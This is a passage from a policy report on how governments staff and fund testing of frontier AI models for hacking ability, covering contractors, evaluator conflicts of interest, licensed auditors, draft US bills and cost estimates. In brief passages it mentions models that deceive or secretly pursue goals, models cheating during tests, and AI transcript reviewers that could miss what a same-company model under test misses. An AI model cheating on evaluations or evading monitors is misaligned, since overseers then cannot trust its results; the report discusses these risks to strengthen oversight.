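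The people who run these programmes can also have conflicts of interest. In August 2026 a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), asked OPM's inspector general to investigate the agency's director, Scott Kupor. CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* concerns his financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner. The allegation does not show that he broke any rule. But OPM is also responsible for the strategic reserve, so doubts about its director's impartiality could make it harder to persuade the public that the reserve is independent.

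An agency that relies on borrowed staff also loses knowledge when they leave. A specialist who has just left a frontier company can teach CAISSI's team new elicitation methods within weeks, but cyber ranges and containment need long-term staff. In AISI's July 2026 incident, testers relied on an old decision about internet access that nobody had reviewed in time. If the people who make such decisions leave every few months, their successors may not know which ones to review.

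## Contractors and outside evaluators

Governments can also pay companies and non-profits to do part of the testing. They buy test tasks and cyber ranges, skilled labour, complete evaluations, and reviews of their own methods. For every purchase, governments still need capable staff to specify the work and judge the result. A cyber range is fairly easy to judge, but judging a complete evaluation takes almost as much skill as doing one.

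The table lists the main public contracts related to cyber testing. NIST bought the last item, and DSIT bought the rest for AISI.

| Purchase | Supplier | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation and advice | Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | £293,151 | February–April 2024 |
| Fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | October 2024–March 2025 |
| Threat modelling for safeguards | Faculty | £298,630 | November 2024–March 2025 |
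| Cyber range, critical infrastructure | Hack The Box | £590,500 | January–June 2025 |
| Cyber range, company network | "SpecOpsInc" | £999,600 | March–April 2025 |
| Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | From July 2025 |
| Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | SaferAI | £63,543 | From October 2025 |
| Cyber test tasks | Analygence | Up to $2.1 million | September 2025–August 2026 |

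The seven British contracts add up to about £9.5 million, much less than AISI spends in a year. There may be others, because DSIT has published some notices late or without much detail. DSIT (2025) announced the £2.3 million contract six months after it ended. The supplier ran a fund for buying outside evaluations, so the £2.3 million probably includes payments to the people who wrote them. Another DSIT contract was for private capture-the-flag tasks and exercises that simulate a whole attack, but its public listing omits the supplier and the price.

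### Test tasks and cyber ranges

AISI contracted out most of the work of building its two ranges. For the company network, the supplier had to provide realistic machines and a complete attack scenario that would run on Inspect, AISI's testing framework (DSIT, 2025). It also had to deliver a solver (a program that completes each task), an automatic grader, and estimates of the skill a human would need, with human results for comparison. DSIT set the same terms for the critical infrastructure range (DSIT, 2025).

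AISI kept elicitation for itself and did not ask the suppliers to build the agent that would attempt the attack. It also told them not to try the tasks on any model whose use is logged, so that developers would not see the tasks.

The contracts fit AISI's two best-known ranges, although the notices don't name them. For example, the company-network contract asked for an automatic grader, and "The Last Ones" scores progress at nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the £999,600 contract paid for that range, AISI got about a year of use from it before a model completed the whole attack in April 2026.

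Buying a range is slow. Bids for the critical infrastructure range closed on 4 October 2024, work began 90 days later, and the contract ended on 30 June 2025. The 90-day wait was almost as long as the average US federal hire takes. Models are improving so quickly, by AISI's measurements, that the buyer's staff have to specify a range for much stronger models that do not exist yet.

Government staff also need to attack the finished range themselves. A working solver proves that one route through the network exists, but an agent may find a shortcut that the designer missed. Staff should also check the supplier's estimates of difficulty, because a range that looks harder is easier to sell. AISI could do this by timing a few of its own experts on part of the attack. These checks require at least one or two people with the skills to build a range, but not enough staff to build every range.

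Computing services need less supervision. According to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*, NIST looked for vendors that could quickly host newly released open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. The centre doesn't have to trust the vendor, because it can run the same questions on its own copy of a model and compare the answers.

CAISSI can also get tests without buying them. Scale AI, which builds tests for public and private clients, signed a research agreement with the centre in February 2025. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions, appeared 20 months after the signing. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions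 private. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions, but that Scale could easily build similar tests in other fields. A company that works without payment presumably hopes for contracts or influence later.

### Skilled labour

NIST's order with Analygence pays for hours of work on cyber test tasks for frontier models. HigherGov (2025), a contract-data site, estimates that the order covers about 13 full-time staff. If that is right, and CAISSI's cyber team has about five employees, the contractors outnumber them by more than two to one. The order's maximum value is about $161,000 per person, close to the middle of CAISSI's own pay range for cyber specialists. But that amount also has to cover overheads and profit, so Analygence probably pays its staff less than CAISSI does. However, HigherGov may have derived the staff number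 from the order's value, which would make the pay comparison circular.

A government that hires contractors by the hour pays for poor tasks as well as good ones, so CAISSI staff have to assign the work, review each task and reject the poor ones. If one employee can supervise five contractors, 13 contractors need two or three supervisors, about half of a five-person cyber team. The order ended on 31 August 2026 with no option to extend it. Unless NIST placed a new one, the centre lost this help just before GPT-6 Astra came out.

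AISI has faced a similar risk. In June 2026, DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security and programme support at the institute because the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). A buyer in that position can't bargain hard or take time to look for a better supplier.

Government employees should keep the power to accept a risk or stop a test, since the public cannot hold a contractor responsible in the same way. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make part of this explicit. Before doing AI work for an agency, contractors, consultants and fellows would have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Contractors could still write tasks and run tests, but probably could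 not decide what the results mean for policy.

### Complete evaluations and the EU tender

AISI was less than three months old when it bought cyber evaluation work. DSIT chose Pattern Labs without a competition on 15 January 2024, and the work started 17 days later (DSIT, 2024). The notice lists two values, £195,434 and £293,151, so DSIT seems to have raised the price by exactly half when it extended the contract. A direct award can fill a gap much faster than hiring, but a new institute may not yet have anyone who can tell whether the work is good.

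The largest contract in the table attracted far more competition. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and a final value twice the original estimate of £2.5 million. Many organisations want this work, but the number of bids does not show how many could do it well. The winner, Rethink Priorities UK, belongs to a research non-profit that does not specialise in security, so it may subcontract some of the technical work.

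CAISSI seems to have kept more of the evaluation in-house. In December 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, listed projects to develop, run and interpret cyber evaluations. These included tests of vulnerability research and exploit development, both automated and with human help.

The European Commission planned to contract out much more of the evaluation process. Its 2025 tender for technical help with AI safety was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the value of the cyber lot as €2 million.

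The contractors must organise workshops with the AI Office, build new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, and adapt existing public tests. They also provide red-teaming and uplift studies when the office needs them, and brief it regularly on new models and elicitation techniques. AISI's two cyber ranges cost €1.8 million (at about €1.15 to the pound), so €2 million will not pay for many new ranges on top of this other work.

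So far, the published results are mostly the names of winners. A consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the weapons lot. Its other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, and it has three subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) sets out three years of work. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks. There seems to be no public announcement of who won the cyber lot, and no public record of a finished product from any lot. The lack of published results is weak evidence of a delay, because the winners announced their selection only in February 2026 and the Commission wants the new tools to stay private.

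In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks contractors to help produce risk models, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". Outsourcing the thresholds is risky because they determine which results count as dangerous, and the Commission can use evaluations to justify restricting a model. AI Office staff therefore need to set the thresholds themselves, after hearing the contractors' advice. They also need to read a sample of transcripts and repeat some runs to check the contractors' elicitation.

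The office probably has people who can do this. It employs more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because the office was one of three members of an international network that ran the network's tests of AI agents on cyber tasks. In the EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Commission promised to expand this capacity.

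### Reviews of a government's own work

DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a £63,543 contract with SaferAI, a French non-profit, to review how AISI assesses risks. SaferAI was the only bidder, and DSIT said it held no competition because no other supplier was technically suitable. At £1,000 a day, the contract would pay for about 64 days of work, which is enough to examine documents and interview staff, but probably not to repeat a large cyber evaluation.

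An outside reviewer can find mistakes that insiders have stopped noticing, such as the old decision on internet access that contributed to AISI's July 2026 incident. The institute under review should not fully control the scope or decide alone what to publish. DSIT or Parliament could set the questions, and AISI would need someone senior enough to make the resulting changes. AISI's planned review with METR would be a stronger test of its openness if METR could publish its findings without AISI's approval.

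### The main evaluators and their other clients

Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and Faculty are among the best-known outside evaluators, but they have different skills. Irregular specialises in offensive security, so it is the closest match for cyber-capability evaluations. METR, an American non-profit, mainly measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and some of its tasks involve cybersecurity. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people or secretly pursue their own goals, which is useful for interpreting an agent's behaviour but does not measure its hacking skill. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) shows that AISI hired Faculty, a London AI company, to improve the institute's classification of attacks and safeguards.

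Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and Faculty have also worked with developers, including OpenAI, which has credited the first three with outside tests of its models. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access. Scale AI has a different conflict, because Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025.

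Governments already depend on developers' goodwill to understand the risks of AI, as the Paris Peace Forum (2026) points out. Hiring evaluators who earn money from the same developers adds a second dependence. Suppose Irregular tested an OpenAI model for AISI and found a serious danger. If it wrote a harsh report, it could lose OpenAI as a client, and OpenAI may be worth more to it than AISI. There is no public evidence that Irregular or any of the others has softened a result for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

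Banning evaluators from working for developers would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the best evaluators, who keep their skills current by testing developers' unreleased models. A narrower rule would be more practical. It would require evaluators to disclose all their clients and bar them from testing a model for a government if they had recently worked for the model's developer.

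The government can also write the final tasks itself and keep them secret until the test, so an evaluator can't reveal them to a client. ExecutiveGov reports that in March 2026 CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined began developing methods for evaluating models while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, an evaluator could test a model without the developer seeing the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. It argues that safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose. This describes the private market well but is too strong overall, since AISI and CAISI also test models. Independent funding would reduce developers' influence over evaluators more than disclosure would, because evaluators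 would no longer need developers as clients.

Accreditation is already under discussion in Europe. The European Commission (2026) invited experienced evaluators to a workshop on the qualifications external evaluators should have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's AISI help set requirements for sensitive uses and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Certification could save buyers time, but cyber testing changes so fast that a certificate based on last year's methods might mean little.

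### Private auditors licensed by the government

The draft Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISSI. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework, and whether that framework reduces catastrophic risks, including cyber risks, to an acceptable level. The developer would have to give the auditor sufficient access, and the auditor would report to CAISSI. CAISSI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

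Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, as Transformer points out, but they could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking their own frameworks. An auditor who found a violation could therefore expose a developer to fines, but could only recommend changes if the framework itself was too weak.

IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the audits as semi-annual. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, a developer would release two or three major models between audits, so semi-annual audits could not replace testing each model before release. The article also describes the auditors as state-licensed, but the summary from Trahan's office assigns licensing to CAISSI.

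Congress had not formally received the bill when Transformer reported on it in the summer, and most Democrats objected to its limits on state laws. OpenAI endorsed a separate audit bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A developer may support audits because it thinks they improve safety, expects to pass them easily, or prefers them to stricter regulation.

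#### The case for licensed auditors

The strongest argument for outside auditors is that they could match AI companies' pay and charge the developers for it. Ten specialists, each paid the $510,000 in the earlier Washington example, would cost $5.1 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer covered, but more than half of CAISSI's appropriation.

The bill's sponsors also expect private auditors to be quicker. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could hire without following civil service rules, and they could expand as more developers came under the law without waiting for Congress to raise a budget. The advantage is much smaller for classified work, because private staff also wait months for security clearances.

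#### The case against

Each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, so it could prefer one that asks fewer questions. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor warns that auditors who do the work properly can be undercut by those who don't. The auditor's firm could benefit from stricter rules, but the reasoning is sound, because an extra week of elicitation costs money and may produce nothing but bad news for the client. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

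The draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, because claims from a single large cyberattack could bankrupt them. But it would also give auditors less reason to be careful, since the main penalty for carelessness would be losing their licence.

Auditors would also have limited access to classified information, so one without a security clearance might accept a developer's safeguards as adequate when the NSA had good reason to disagree. An auditor with several clients would know about weaknesses in many companies' models and defences, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

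The most serious objection is that CAISSI may be too weak to check the auditors. To revoke an auditor's licence for using obsolete methods, it would need staff who know the current methods, and staff can only stay up to date by running tests themselves. CAISSI has testing agreements with five large developers. If each had two audits a year, the centre would receive ten reports a year, about one every five weeks. Its cyber team of perhaps five people could read them all, but would struggle to repeat part of each audit while also testing new models.

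Financial auditing offers a partial model. American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect those firms and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Similar rules would help with AI evaluators, although accountants have the advantage of long-established standards. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An inspector can more easily show that an auditor broke an accounting rule than that an AI evaluator should have tried harder to make a model hack.

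The draft tries to strengthen CAISSI by giving it more money and letting it pay technical experts above the federal scale. The licensing scheme depends heavily on both. If Congress created the auditors before strengthening CAISSI, developers could advertise a government-licensed audit that nobody in government had been able to check.

### The same small labour market

Outsourcing relieves the staff shortage best where ordinary security specialists can do the work. Hack The Box sells hacking exercises, so its staff can build a cyber range for AISI without leaving their jobs or accepting a civil service salary. Governments can also pay a supplier for only the few months it takes to build the range.

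Complete evaluations and audits draw on a much smaller group of people, and the same suppliers already appear on several governments' lists. SecureBio has contracts with the European Commission and CAISSI (SecureBio, 2026), and it was one of only five suppliers in NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods and belongs to the same EU consortium as SecureBio. These examples mostly concern biology and general risk assessment, and there may be more choice in cyber testing. But NIST received only two bids for its cyber tasks, partly because it limited the competition to small businesses.

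Licensed auditors could make hiring harder for the governments that rely on them. If five developers each hired an auditor with ten cyber specialists, the auditors would need 50 specialists, about ten times the estimated size of CAISI's cyber team. Some would come from AI companies or security firms, which would increase the number of people doing independent tests. But the easiest people to recruit would be those already testing models at CAISI and AISI, who have the right experience and earn much less than a private auditor could pay.

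## Estimates of what enough capacity would cost

A team of ten that tests frontier models for hacking ability would cost the US government about $9 million a year, according to the worked estimate below. CAISI's entire appropriation is $10 million, and it has six teams. Published plans for a larger centre range from $26 million to $155 million a year. The organisations that published these plans want the government to spend more, but they give enough detail for outsiders to check many of their assumptions.

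### Three plans for a larger centre

The most expensive plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes 80 to 150 technical staff at $67–155 million a year, after a set-up cost of $155–275 million. The centre would have its own computer cluster, cut off from outside networks and able to withstand hackers working for a foreign government. This would let it hold a copy of an unreleased model, which some tests require, with much less risk of theft.

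The building and its security probably account for most of the set-up cost, because the cluster needs only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. Even at an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, a sixth of the lowest set-up estimate. FAS also cites researchers who think no existing data centre is secure enough. The builders would therefore have to solve new technical problems, which makes the final construction cost much harder to predict than the cost of staff.

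In November 2025 Egan, Michaels and Withers proposed a cheaper centre in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their budget is $59.2 million a year for 100 employees, ten of them cyber experts. They assume a salary of $190,000 plus 80 per cent for benefits and overheads, or about $342,000 per employee. Staff account for 58 per cent of the budget, and contracts, grants, events and travel for most of the rest.

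After Mythos Preview came out, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. In these estimates, each employee costs about $350,000, and computing is set at 8 per cent of the amount for staff and overheads. The table's staff and computing figures for IFP are approximate because they are calculated from its totals and percentages.

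| | FAS | CNAS | IFP, limited | IFP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $67–155 million | $59.2 million | $26 million | $84 million |
| Set-up cost | $155–275 million | None | None | None |
| Staff | 80–150 technical | 100 in total | About 57 in total | About 185 in total |
| Computing | 128–512 chips, plus Energy Department computers | $5 million | About $1.8 million | About $5.7 million |
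| Own secure facility | Yes | No | No | No |

The plans' costs are more similar when measured per technical employee. FAS's plan would cost $0.84–1.03 million a year for each one, and CNAS's would cost about $0.91 million, if its 65 sector experts, scientists and information security specialists count as technical. AISI's budget is about $0.8 million per technical employee. Salary is thus only about a fifth of what an institute needs for each specialist, and a budget that covers little more than pay would leave testers without enough computing power or anything to test models on.

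IFP's figure is probably too low for cyber testing. Its plan assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so that staff can move from building tests to running them. But models had completed both of AISI's custom cyber ranges by late May 2026, about a year after the contracts that probably paid for them.

### A cyber team for $9 million

The example budget is for ten people, the number CNAS assigns to cyber and the number XBOW used to test Mythos Preview. They test twelve models a year on four cyber ranges, with 20 scored attempts per model on each range. They also make an equal number of practice attempts to find the tools and prompts that get the best performance from each model, for a total of 1,920 attempts a year.

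Each attempt uses 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for Mythos Preview. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens across input and output, an attempt costs $1,000. The team replaces two of its four ranges each year at the average price in AISI's two contracts, about $1.1 million per range.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 people at $350,000 | $3.5 million |
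| Model use | 1,920 attempts at $1,000 | $1.9 million |
| Ranges | Two new ones | $2.1 million |
| Secure computing | Space and servers in an existing classified facility | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $9.0 million |

The figure for secure computing is little more than a guess. The token price is also uncertain because prices differ widely between models and developers may not charge for pre-release tests.

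The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the row on pay, each employee gets the $510,000 package from the earlier Washington example and costs about $600,000 with overheads.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Ranges cost twice as much | $11.1 million |
| The government matches AI companies' pay | $11.5 million |
| The team has 20 people | $12.5 million |
| The team has its own facility, at FAS's lowest set-up cost spread over ten years | $23.0 million |
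| Each attempt uses ten times as many tokens | $26.3 million |

The token budget affects the estimate most. A tenfold increase is plausible, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit, and newer models can probably use even longer attempts. That increase would raise the cost of model use to $19.2 million, more than three times what CNAS or IFP allows for all of a centre's computing. Giving the larger budget only to the year's three strongest models would reduce the total to about $13 million, but the team would then risk underestimating the other nine.

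Matching company pay adds only $2.5 million because the team is small. The main obstacle to higher pay for a cyber team is therefore the federal pay rules. Cost would become a serious problem only if the government had to pay everyone else at the centre the same.

CAISI's $10 million appropriation would cover this team and leave $1 million for the other five, enough for about three employees. Its real cyber team is probably about half the size of this hypothetical one. At $350,000 each, the centre's roughly 30 technical staff would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than its appropriation, which helps explain why it needs a loan.

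With $20 million, it could pay for the cyber team and about 31 other employees, as long as they needed no computing or contractors. It could not afford the version with ten times as many tokens. With $100 million, it could afford that version and have about $74 million left for everything else.

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. That amount is a ceiling, and the centre would get no money until Congress passed a separate spending law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

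Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it and said it was not yet possible to know the right amount. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer reported that a procedural rule stops newly introduced bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The bill's figure is therefore very weak evidence of what lawmakers think the work costs.

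The White House has asked for more than the bill would authorise. According to IFP, the 2027 budget request includes $27 million for the centre, $16 million of it for expansion, including faster testing of frontier models. Officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out, so it doesn't reflect the extra work such models have created.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), lists committee approval on 25 June as the latest action on that bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The centre's funding for 2027 was also late. The Senate Appropriations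 Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills for the year on 12 November, six weeks after the financial year began.

The draft *Great American AI Act* (2026) would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. That money would also have to pay for overseeing the private auditors the centre licenses, so the cyber team would get only part of it. The centre could keep unspent money for later years, which would help the team buy a cyber range or recruit a specialist at short notice. It could also charge fees to the auditors and to large developers. These fees could cover its costs without a new vote in Congress each year, but the centre would then depend partly on income from companies whose models it tests.

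Obernolte and Trahan have introduced the draft's audit and transparency rules as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As far as public records show, the $100 million is still a proposal.

### What a law would add to money

The Commerce Secretary can currently rename the centre or change its work without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would set the centre's duties in law and require the department to appoint a director within three months. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access could help the centre more than a larger budget would, since its test results seem to have had little influence on the June 2026 export controls.

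The bill would also let the centre appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them as much as the vice president, roughly $290,000. That is nearly 50 per cent above the standard federal pay cap and close to the $300,000 salary in the Washington example, though without the shares. If the 15 experts were split evenly across six teams, the cyber team would get two or three. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-expert limit but withdrew that amendment too. The Great American AI Act has no such limit.

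The Commerce Secretary would have to report to Congress each year on staffing gaps at CAISI. The report would cost little, and it would be useful because lawmakers now have to judge the centre's capacity mostly from press reports and think tank estimates.

The bill would provide only limited stability, though. It gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so it would not have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns after four days. It lets the director publish evaluations but does not require it, so officials could probably halt publication again. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years, though the bill authorises funding for six. Under the Great American AI Act, it would expire after three years, but CAISSI can employ some of its specialists for four.

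### Moving the centre or building a laboratory

Some lawmakers want to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that they have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Great American AI Act would keep the centre in Commerce but separate it from NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act allows the Commerce Secretary to study a move within the department but does not require one.

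The Energy Department would be the most useful place to move cyber testing. It already has classified computers, so the centre might avoid much of the set-up cost FAS estimates, and its laboratories can hire people outside the civil service. But the move would take staff time away from tests, and some staff might leave. Lending the centre space in one of the department's laboratories would bring much of the benefit without a reorganisation. FAS recommends something similar as a temporary measure.

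The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a National AI Laboratory, which the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. Like the energy laboratories, it could pay more and recruit faster than CAISI, and it would promise researchers freedom to publish. A small version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, as a guide to the full version.

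That comparison understates the laboratory's cost. The institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, roughly half of what CNAS and IFP assume for each person at CAISSI. If 700 employees cost $350,000 each, the laboratory would need $245 million a year before it bought any computing. It would cost even more if it used its freedom to match AI companies' pay.

Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up after they were announced, so one announced in December 2026 would open in the middle of 2028. Commerce must also show that no existing organisation can do the work and that the department itself has the expertise to judge the laboratory's results. That expertise is mostly at CAISSI, so the government would have to strengthen the centre even if it built the laboratory.

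### Authority and duplication

A larger budget would not oblige anyone to act on CAISSI's findings. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep the centre's testing agreements voluntary and give it no power to regulate. If a developer gives the centre information, the Act would also bar governments from using it to regulate that developer's related activities. This might make developers more open, but it could also prevent officials from using the centre's evidence of a serious danger.

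The objection is right about the limits of money, but it is a weak argument against hiring testers. Other parts of government can already restrict a model, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls, and they need good technical evidence to do so sensibly. AISI has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer judges that it has more influence across its government than CAISI has. Skilled staff and close links to decision-makers can evidently make up for some of the missing authority.

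A larger centre might also repeat work that the NSA or the developers already do. The draft Great American AI Act would require the Commerce Secretary to keep a new programme of AI test facilities from duplicating the work of the Energy Department and private companies, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*. The summary does not mention the NSA in this context, although the NSA has the larger role in cyber testing under the June order. IFP assigns few staff to general capability tests because companies already do them well, and expects other agencies to share the work of building some specialised tests.

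Some duplicate testing is worth paying for. If CAISSI and a developer test the same model separately and only one gets it to complete an attack, the government learns that the other's elicitation was too weak. Two agencies gain much less from building nearly identical ranges at $1.1 million each. The agencies could share ranges and still choose their own tools and prompts, provided the NSA was willing to put some of its tasks on networks that CAISSI's staff can use.

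A second team of ten would cost $9 million a year, about a tenth of the price of the F-35 fighter to which IFP compares its full budget. Wasting people would be worse than wasting that money. If CAISI recruited its ten specialists from the NSA, the government would pay more without gaining any testers.

### How much AI tools could save

AI may reduce the number of people a test team needs. AISI's software already does some of the work of repeating tests and following transcripts, and AI models simulated the outside world in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. There seems to be no published measurement of the working hours this saves.

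Even large savings in labour would not cut the budget much. If AI tools let five people do the work of ten, the example budget would fall by $1.75 million, or 19 per cent. If the team then ran twice as many attempts, the extra model use would cost $1.9 million, which is more than the saving. Automation could still make recruitment much easier, because the team would need only five good specialists instead of ten.

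The tools would save more if they could also build ranges. Frontier models can already write software and configure computers, so they could probably do much of the routine work of building a simulated network. A person would still have to check that the network is realistic and has no unintended shortcut. AISI would also want to make sure that no model was tested on a range it had built.

Reading transcripts, which according to IFP can run to hundreds of pages, is harder to automate fully. An AI reader could flag suspicious passages, but it might miss the same things as the model under test, especially if both came from the same company. AISI could measure this risk by having people and AI tools separately review the same few hundred transcripts. It could then publish how many hours each took and how many cases of cheating each missed.
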